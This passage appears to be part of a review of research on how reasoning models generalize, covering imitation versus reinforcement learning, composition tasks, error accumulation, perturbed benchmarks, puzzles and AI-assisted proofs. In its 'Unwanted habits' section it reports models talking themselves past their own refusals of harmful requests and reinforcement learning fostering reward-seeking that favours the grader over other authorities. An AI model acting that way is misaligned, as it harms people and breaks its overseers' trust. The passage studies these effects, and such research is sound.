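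SFT can also penalize correct solutions that differ from its examples. In the card game, 4 + 10 × (7 − 5) and (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 are both correct, but training a model to imitate the second makes it less likely to produce the first. With a reward for the right answer, both solutions score the same. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is why reinforcement learning restores transfer on problems with several valid solutions.

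### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues propose that larger sets of solutions help because they contain more rare methods. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, which gave 138 categories, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. They counted only methods that appeared at least 100 times, and found that the number of rare methods grew as they increased the solutions per problem from one to eight.

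To test whether this matters, they replaced the solutions that used rare methods with other solutions from the same model. On MMLU-Pro, the policy trained on the modified set used rare methods 455 times and reached the right answer in 40 of those cases, compared with 108 of 550 for the policy trained on the original set. On MMLU-Pro+, it reached the right answer in 21 of 431 cases, compared with 84 of 589.

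This shows that training on rare methods makes the policy use them more. It is weaker evidence that these methods improve transfer, because many answers on both tests may have been unreadable. If training on the full set also taught the policy to give its answers more clearly, the number of right answers would rise for that reason too.

A theorem about a one-layer transformer makes the idea more precise. Each training question can be solved by K methods and contains a cue for each, while each test question contains the cue for only one. SFT succeeds if the cued method makes up at least 1/log K of the training solutions, but gives the right answer at most half the time if the share is 1/K or less. For K = 100, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. RLVR learns all the methods about equally well and succeeds on any mixture of test questions.

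The result for RLVR assumes that the model initially treats all the methods alike. The reward does too, so every method gets the same update. But a pretrained model usually has strong preferences and may never sample a rare method. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, that SFT tends to widen the range of solutions a model explores while reinforcement learning narrows it. The theorem explains how SFT could miss rare methods, but its account of RLVR may not apply to real models.

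### Correct steps in failed solutions

Imitating solutions with wrong answers could help because they can still contain many valid steps. The storeroom attempt, for example, correctly finds four boxes before writing 4 × 6 = 26. GRPO penalizes that whole solution, while SFT trains the model to imitate all of it, including the error.

Hou and colleagues had two language models judge 10,000 failed solutions from each source. The first model rated the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% of them, and the second in 82%. The researchers checked 200 of each model's judgements by hand and disagreed with 3 of the first model's and 15 of the second's. These ratings suggest that much of the text was worth imitating, although "mostly correct" is a loose standard, since one invalid step is enough to spoil a solution.

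Replacing about 10,000 of the failed solutions with new right-answer ones lowered the general average from 43.7 to 43.4. This changed only a tenth of the failed solutions, so it is weak evidence that the two kinds are equally useful. Three passes through the right-answer solutions alone used nearly as much compute as training with the failed solutions included, but transferred less well.

That last result seems to conflict with the finding by Ren and colleagues that repetition works better than variety. One possible reason is that the full set used by Hou and colleagues already included each problem about eight times, with a different solution each time, while Ren and colleagues compared repetition with seeing each problem once. Neither study tested this explanation.

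Other researchers have also found that flawed rationales can be useful. Hou and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues (2026), who trained models of several sizes on complete failed solutions and found better transfer than from correct-answer solutions alone. Yu, Guo and colleagues report that Chandra and colleagues (2025) found that rationales paraphrased by a language model can work better than human-written ones, even when the paraphrases contain errors. A rationale can therefore teach a useful way of working without being valid throughout, so good transfer doesn't show that a model learned from sound reasoning.

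### Unwanted habits

A model can also carry harmful habits over to new tasks. Ren and colleagues found that imitating long mathematical reasoning made all three models they tested more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the training data contained only mathematics. Training on the final write-ups of the same solutions had a much smaller effect. After training on long reasoning, 67% of responses to harmful requests contained passages in which the model gave itself reasons to help, for example by calling the request educational, compared with 31% after training on the write-ups and 6% before training. They suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles and was treating its own refusal as one.

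Reinforcement learning may spread a different habit, seeking reward for its own sake. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough variety can make it dominant even when it starts very rare. Variety would then discourage narrow shortcuts, like adding shelves to boxes, but encourage reward-seeking, a much broader shortcut. The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught models that their grader and another authority wanted different things, and found that reinforcement learning can make models side more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make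 Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

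## Longer and recombined problems

The pretraining data of the models in the previous section may have included some of the methods they seemed to transfer. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a small model from scratch on an invented task, because they then know exactly which operations, combinations and lengths were in its training data.

### Two operations on letters

In the best-known study of this kind, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a pessimistic conclusion. They trained models from scratch on two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Each problem gives a string and two operations, and the model writes the string after the first operation before it answers. For APPL with F1 and then F2, it should write NCCY and answer CCYN. A response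 counts as correct only if every letter of both the intermediate string and the answer is right.

| Test problems | Example of training | Example of test | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination | F1F2 | F1F2 | 100% |
| New combination | F1F2, F2F1, F2F2 | F1F1 | 0.01% |
| One new operation | F1F1 | F1F2 | 0% |
| Only new operations | F2F2 | F1F1 | 0% |

Even the 0.01% was a coincidence. F1 and F2 turn ANAN into the same string, so a model that applies the wrong operation still gets the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings (about 0.006%) have this property.

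The zeros for new operations are unsurprising, because "F1" is only a label, and a model cannot infer its meaning if it never appeared in training.

The result for new combinations is more informative, but the task has only two operations to recombine. With F1F1 held out, two of the three training combinations (F1F2 and F2F1) give the same answer, because the order of these operations doesn't matter. A model can therefore fit the training data with the rule "if F1 appears anywhere, replace the letters and move the first one to the end", without learning F1 as a separate operation. The errors fit this explanation. Given APPL and F1F1, the models tended to follow the F1F2 pattern, which gives CCYN instead of APPL. Ten operations would give 100 possible pairs, making such a shortcut much harder to fit.

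### Right steps with wrong answers, and the reverse

On the held-out combination, the models always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning is only imitation. But a problem with two operations has only one intermediate string, so the answer is itself the second step. The models got the first step right and the second wrong, rather than writing a complete valid derivation and ignoring it.

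In the reverse case, models trained only on F1F2 and tested on F2F1 got every answer right and every intermediate string wrong. For APPL, they wrote NCCY instead of PPLA as the intermediate string but still reached the correct answer, CCYN. These solutions are flawed positives, like the storeroom solution that adds shelves to boxes, and would receive the full outcome reward.

To remove the coincidence, the researchers added an operation F3 that reverses the string, so that the order of the operations matters. Models trained on F2F3 and tested on F3F2, or vice versa, got every step and every answer wrong.

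### Length, format and a few new examples

Models trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. They added or dropped letters, which kept their output at the usual length. Models trained on problems with one number of operations also failed on problems with a different number. These tests have the same weakness as the combination test, because if every training string has four letters, the data fit the rule "write four letters" as well as the rule "write as many letters as the input has". Results on new lengths improved when the researchers grouped the training text and cut it into segments up to a maximum length, instead of padding each example.

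For the format test, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question and ran two pretrained models that they had fine-tuned on the letter task. With 5% noise, accuracy fell from 100% to 32% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10% for Qwen3-14B, and with 30% noise both were close to zero. Some of these changes alter the problem as well as its format. For example, deleting a letter from APPL makes it a three-letter problem. Changing words other than the letters and the operation labels reduced accuracy less.

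The pretrained models did little better on new combinations. LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%, so the failure isn't limited to small models trained from scratch.

However, the models generally learned to handle the unseen combination quickly, after further training in which it made up only 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues see this as a patch that widens the training distribution. The same result would be expected if the models had already learned most of the task and needed a few examples to rule out a wrong rule. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

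### A bound that stops at the edge of the data

Zhao and colleagues support their view with an inequality:

test risk ≤ training risk + 2B × TV + B√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Risk is the average loss, B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of training and test problems, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of problems. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

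With no overlap, the right-hand side is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative. It is already uninformative at a TV of 0.5. Even an informative upper bound on loss couldn't show that a model must fail. The last term is also valid only for a model chosen without looking at the training examples, so it doesn't apply to any trained model. A second theorem concludes that success falls exponentially as a problem becomes more novel, but it assumes that each new feature multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, which is nearly the same claim.

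TV also compares whole problems, so it places a new combination of two familiar operations as far from the training data as a problem in a different language. Explaining when written steps help requires comparing the steps.

### Adding up the errors of single steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, do this. Their argument looks for the first wrong step. Until then, everything the model has written is what a correct solution would contain, so if each kind of step was in the training data, the model is still in a familiar situation. A problem can therefore go wrong only if some step fails from a correct starting point. If p_t is the chance of that at step t,

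P(wrong answer) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T.

The theorem itself is about loss:

final risk ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (sum of the step risks),

where k is the number of tokens per step. The multiplier doesn't depend on the number of steps, but it can be large. With ten tokens per step and a largest loss of 4.6, it is 66, so the theorem is more useful for showing how errors grow than for predicting accuracy.

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, errors are independent, and it never corrects them, it solves a 10-step problem with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and a 100-step problem with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Summing the error rates of the steps guarantees only that these probabilities are at least 90% and 0%. To solve 90% of the 100-step problems, the model would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step. Liang and colleagues construct a task where an error always persists to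 the end, so no proof could show that error doesn't grow with length in general. A model that checks and repairs its work could do better.

The guarantee has two main conditions. First, the steps must resemble those in training, and the bound gains an extra term for each step that differs. Second, the model's context must contain everything the next step needs. The letter task shows how the first condition can fail even when the operations are familiar. After writing NCCY, the model still has "F1F1" in its context, a pair it has never seen. If its next step depends on that pair, the situation is new.

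### Five operations with the state written out

Liang and colleagues tested the theory with Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations are reversing the string, swapping letters in pairs, doubling each letter, removing repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. At every step the model writes the current string and the remaining operations. They trained Qwen3-4B by imitation on about 5,000 steps in total, divided into problems of different lengths. The table shows accuracy by number of operations in the test problem.

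| Training problems | Steps written out | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 operation | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 operations | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 and 5 operations | Yes | 100 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 operations | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

Written steps help a lot here, and models trained on short problems do well on problems three times as long. But accuracy falls faster than the simple calculation predicts. If solving a nine-operation problem were like solving three separate three-operation problems, the model in the second row would solve 0.993³, or 98%, of the longest problems instead of 79%. The model in the first row would solve 77% instead of 22%. So the steps in long problems must be harder or less familiar than those in short ones. For example, doubling can make the strings much longer, and the list of remaining operations is longer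 than any in training.

A second experiment is more like the test that the letter models failed. The researchers held out one operation by showing it in training only on its own, never in a longer problem. Accuracy on problems with nine operations ranged from 67% to 87%, depending on which operation was held out. The lowest figure was for doubling, where accuracy without written steps was 3.4%. If the operations in the test problems were chosen at random, about 87% of the problems contain the held-out one, so the model must usually have combined it with others.

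Writing out the full state at each step also helped on longer problems. When the steps no longer repeated the current input and the remaining operations, average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-operation problems but hardly changed on three-operation problems.

The evidence from ordinary mathematics is weaker. Liang and colleagues trained two models on 30,000 solutions from MetaMathQA, a public training set, and tested them on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-3B scored 79.2% after training with written steps and 19.4% after training on answers alone. Choosing training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer changed the score by less than a percentage point. But they acknowledge that the two datasets belong to the same family, so the shift was small. Deleting or corrupting one step in half of the training solutions lowered the score only to 75.7%.

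### When written steps help and when they hurt

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, treat a chain of thought as a series of questions. A *chain rule* turns the original problem and the answers so far into the next question, and the model answers it. For 7 × 26, the questions are 7 × 2, 10 × 14, 7 × 6 and 140 + 42. The *reasoning risk* is the average loss of the final answer,

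R = E[loss(model's answer after K steps, true answer)],

where the average is over any distribution of test problems, including one that shares nothing with the training data. If following the rule with correct answers always solves the problem, the risk is at most the sum of two parts:

- The *oracle-trajectory risk* is the model's error on the last question when all the earlier answers are correct.
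- The *trajectory-mismatch risk* is the difference between the model's answer to the last question it actually reaches and its answer to the one it should have reached.

If the model answers 15 to 7 × 2 and makes no other mistake, it ends with 150 + 42 = 192 instead of 140 + 42 = 182. The first part is zero because the model can add 140 and 42, so the mismatch accounts for the whole error of 10.

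Written steps help when they turn an unfamiliar problem into familiar questions. A model that has seen only single-digit multiplication, multiplication by ten and addition can work out 7 × 26 by combining them. Written steps hurt when they add more errors than they prevent. A model that answers a kind of question directly with 95% accuracy would fall to about 90% if it took ten steps with a 1% error rate each.

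The mismatch depends on how errors grow. Let φ limit how much the model's answer changes when the question changes slightly, and let δ limit how much the next question changes when earlier questions and answers do. Multiplying by ten, as in the example, turns an error of 1 into an error of 10. If φ ≥ 1 or δ ≤ 1, the worst-case mismatch is proportional to

(1 − (φδ)^(K−1)) / (1 − φδ),

or to K − 1 when φδ = 1. With δ = 1 and 11 steps, this factor is about 2 for φ = 0.5, 10 for φ = 1 and 1,023 for φ = 2. Errors can also grow exponentially when φδ is below 1, if δ is above 1 and the chain rule keeps magnifying differences between questions.

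Zhang and colleagues also prove that these limits are necessary. Without a limit on the model, the chain rule or the loss, the mismatch can be as large as the loss allows, even for a model that is always extremely close to the truth. For answers that are either right or wrong, their upper bound is less useful than the sum of step errors. The bound uses the model's largest error on any question, and a single wrong answer makes that error as large as possible.

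The theory also assumes a fixed number of steps and a chain rule available from the start. It doesn't explain how a model learns which questions to ask.

### Reinforcement learning on separate skills

A model might learn two skills separately and still fail to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often raised accuracy above 69% on individual mathematical skills, but the gains seldom carried over to problems that required combining two of them.

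Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suggest that models lack practice at combining skills. They invented 25 functions on strings, gave them meaningless names such as func_16, and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply each one from memory. They then trained the model using GRPO with a reward for the final answer, and tested it on functions left out of the GRPO stage.

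After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model's accuracy was about 90% on single functions, less than 25% on nested pairs and almost zero on three or more. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs raised accuracy on three functions by less than one percentage point. The ability to combine functions also carried over to Countdown, an arithmetic game, as long as the model had already learned the game's basic skills.

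This fits how outcome rewards work. Single-function problems never require the model to pass one function's result to another, so the reward can't favour solutions that do this well. The results are still far from reliable composition. Even a model that applied each function correctly only 80% of the time would solve 51% of the three-function problems if its errors were independent.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry with data structures such as arrays and search trees. Training on single insertions and deletions helped little with long sequences of them, while training on sequences also helped with single operations. The gap was widest on problems where the model had to work on separate branches and then merge the results. Single-skill training left accuracy near zero on larger problems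 of this kind, although the model had almost mastered the individual skills.

It is less clear how much combining a model must already be able to do before reinforcement learning helps. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if the earlier imitation data had included two-part examples. The paper describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. Starting success rates probably explain the difference. Llama could already solve some pairs, so there were right answers to reward, whereas a policy learns nothing from a group of solutions that are all wrong.

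*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning. Training the model to imitate some composed examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, accuracy was 48% after imitation and 61% after reinforcement learning.

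Other studies suggest that training adds new combinations beyond those the model could already produce by luck. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, pretrained a model on known chains of symbol replacements. After training with a final-answer reward, it solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could write expressions with structures missing from training. The models had persistent trouble with expressions that had most of their operations in the right-hand part, even compared with others of the same depth.

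The pattern also appears in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Training on these pairs instead of the original problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58.5% to 78.4%.

### Where the optimistic and pessimistic results agree

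The sharpest disagreement is between Zhao and colleagues, whose models almost never handled a new combination, and Liang and colleagues, whose models usually did. Pretraining alone can't explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-14B also scored 0.01%, while Liang and colleagues used a smaller Qwen3 model. Models trained from scratch can also succeed, since Ran-Milo and colleagues' one-layer network followed chains of arrows further than it had in training. More likely causes are the number of operations, the examples of each operation on its own, and the full written state, but neither study varied all of these separately. The model in Atom-Task also seems to have had a worked example in its prompt, because the main results for three-operation training are identical to those with one example. Without the example, accuracy on seven operations was 82.5% instead of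 88.9%.

The two sides agree that a model can't apply an operation it has no information about, and that a model trained on a single length or a few combinations may learn a rule that works only for those. Written steps help more with longer or recombined problems when the model has learned each operation on the kinds of input it will meet, and when the training problems are varied enough that a shortcut fits them worse than the step-by-step method does. The steps must also record everything the next step needs, and the error rate per step must be low enough for the length of the problem. Reinforcement learning also requires that some training problems need the operations to be combined, and that the policy already solves a few of those problems.

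In most of these artificial tasks, the question lists the operations and their order. In a word problem, the model has to work these out itself, so it can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it chose the wrong steps.

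## Large reasoning models on altered and new problems

Outsiders don't know what the leading developers trained their models on, so they can't hold out an operation or a length, as researchers do with small models. Instead, they take a problem that a model can probably solve, change it, and see whether accuracy falls. They could change the storeroom problem (2 shelves, 2 boxes on each, 6 jars in each box, 5 jars break) in several ways.

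| Change | Example | Why accuracy might fall |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 3 shelves with 4 boxes on each | The model had memorized the answer, or the arithmetic is harder |
| An irrelevant fact | Seven of the jars have blue lids | The model tries to use every number in the question |
| A condition that defeats the usual method | Each shelf holds twice as many boxes as the one below | The model multiplies anyway, or the new method is harder |
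| Larger size | The shelves stand in aisles, and the aisles in warehouses | Errors accumulate over more steps |
| A newly written problem | A question from this year's exam | The model had seen the older questions, or the new ones are harder |

Nearly every kind of fall has an explanation that involves memory or habit and another that involves only difficulty.

### New numbers and newer exams

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, which generally did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

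The data didn't fully support that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and took into account that versions of the same question are not independent. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight models. For five of those eight, it was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, so part of the fall may come from harder arithmetic. But the retest doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. A score of 80% on the 100 original questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so the test could easily miss a real fall of a few points.

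Newer models no longer have this problem on grade-school questions. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each problem into a program that generates new versions and computes their answers. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Average accuracy on GSM8K was 0.35 points higher on the new versions than on the originals.

On competition problems, however, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 84.5% to 70.3%, and every model did worse. In some cases, a model solved the original problem but, when the numbers changed, reused a feature of its solution that no longer applied. The fall was half as large for AIME 2025, which had been public for less time. On Beyond-AIME, a set of equally hard but less widely used problems, accuracy hardly changed.

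Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the specific AIME problems. Another possible explanation is that exam writers choose numbers that work out neatly, so new numbers make the same method messier. Beyond-AIME is a good control for this because the same process produced its new versions, although 11 of the 100 only restated the original. Familiarity is therefore the more likely explanation, but it accounts for about 14 points, and the models still solved 70% of the problems with numbers they had probably never seen.

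*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, although people did better. This also suggests that models were more familiar with the older problems, but it is weaker evidence, since what makes an exam hard for people may not make it hard for models.

### Distractions and defeated methods

Irrelevant information still causes errors. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on graduate economics problems and found that adding a red herring, which left the correct answer unchanged, lowered accuracy by about 12 points for models both with and without a reasoning mode. The wrong answers came with complete derivations, and the models were more confident in them, so a reader would have had no warning. Models without a reasoning mode tended to settle on one wrong answer, while reasoning models varied their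 answers, so asking a reasoning model the same question several times might expose some of these errors.

Models have become better at trick questions. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning questions, previously reported that people outperformed every model. That claim has since been crossed out, along with the comparison between Claude Fable's 81.9% and a human baseline of 83.7% from only nine people.

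Changes to formatting affect some models much more than others. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to the text of AIME problems. Most leading closed models still did well, but open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude also did badly, because it refused many of the altered prompts. The benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, but they are weak evidence that the model could not have solved the problems.

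MATH-Perturb tests whether models keep using a familiar method when a problem changes. It pairs each original problem with a simple alteration, which the original method still solves, and a hard one, which needs a different method. In *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the simple versions and 84% of the hard ones. All six models in the study did worse on the hard versions, but their approach also differed more from the one they had used on the original problem. So they didn't simply repeat the old solution, though they may have reused parts of it that no longer worked.

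### Puzzles of rising size

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. They also began to write less reasoning close to that size, even though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

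Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised two main objections. The first concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so no model could have solved it. The objection was correct, and the revised version of the original paper leaves those puzzles out. The paper's conclusion about River Crossing doesn't depend on them, because most of the models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

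The second objection was that long Hanoi solutions run into output limits, and that models sometimes stop early on purpose. Several models wrote a correct program for the 15-disk puzzle when asked for one. But accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, and by Lawsen's own estimate a 12-disk solution fits within the 64,000 tokens available. With ten disks, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory.

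Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removes the problem of long outputs, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty.

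Newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro still fail abruptly as puzzles grow. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found this pattern on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. They argue that a model using a genuine algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to brittle heuristics.

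This doesn't follow for Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model has learned the correct algorithm but gets one move in 1,000 wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Accuracy falls from good to almost zero within five disks, although the model's method and error rate stay the same. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) partly supports this explanation. Its experiments gave models an explicit algorithm for Hanoi and shuffled the disk labels so that the models couldn't reproduce a memorized solution. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences of moves, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method, not finding it.

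Individual moves must also have become harder in larger puzzles, because a constant error rate can't fully explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. Similarly, the models trained on Atom-Task did worse on long problems than expected from their accuracy on short ones.

The problem size at which models fail also changes quickly. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved all five normal instances of several logic puzzles, including Tents and Keen, but none of the five hard ones. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), three leading models from April 2026 solved none of 200 very hard Sudoku puzzles. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the 50 it attempted, and 14 of its 23 failures came from reaching the output limit. Progress was uneven, since it solved only 26% of a set of hard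 mazes. Still, a collapse in one generation of models is poor evidence of a fundamental limit.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model can have high average accuracy and still be unreliable on a given question. To test for this, Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

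The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues also compared how often each model succeeded on a family at least once with how often it succeeded every time. Across all 18 models, the difference ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

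The best models' lower consistency scores can come from occasional slips as well as from a method that works on only some versions of a problem. A model that has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly, with independent errors, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Consistency still matters to anyone who relies on a model for many small tasks.

The test also measures vision more than reasoning. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

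Kelly and colleagues chose the original question in each family partly because models had failed it. Five models tried each candidate four times, and at least one of the 20 attempts had to be wrong. This is a fairly loose filter, since a question that every model gets right 97% of the time would have a 46% chance of passing. The selection still means the scores don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and have published only about a fifth of them, which makes the rest less likely to end up in training data.

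Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, used a much stricter filter. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), the organisers rejected every question that a leading model could answer at the time. GPT-4o then scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. The scores were this low because of the filter, and the models would have scored much higher on expert-level questions chosen without it.

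### Problems nobody had solved

An open mathematical problem has no published solution that a model could have memorized. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step is valid. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

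These results show that language models can do more than reproduce solutions from their training data, but not how far a model could get alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A new proof may also combine many familiar steps, so it is evidence of recombination on a very large scale but not necessarily of wholly new methods.

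The proof can't be a flawed positive, because Lean rejects any invalid step. The remaining risk is that the code states a different theorem from the intended one, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the original conjecture.

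Checking also helps explain how a proof can run to 17 million lines when models go wrong in a puzzle after 100 moves. Without checks, a model would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting all 17 million right. With a checker, it can find an invalid step and try again, so errors don't accumulate.

Valid steps can be unreadable. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for people to read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that this version had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

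A single proof also doesn't reveal a success rate. Developers announce the problems their models solve but seldom say how many others they tried, so the announced results are selected for success, the opposite of a test built from questions that models have failed. If each independent attempt at a problem had a 0.1% chance of success, 5,000 attempts would have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one proof, and Lean would identify it. Someone who asks only once, about a subject with no such checker, would have a 0.1% chance of getting a correct answer.
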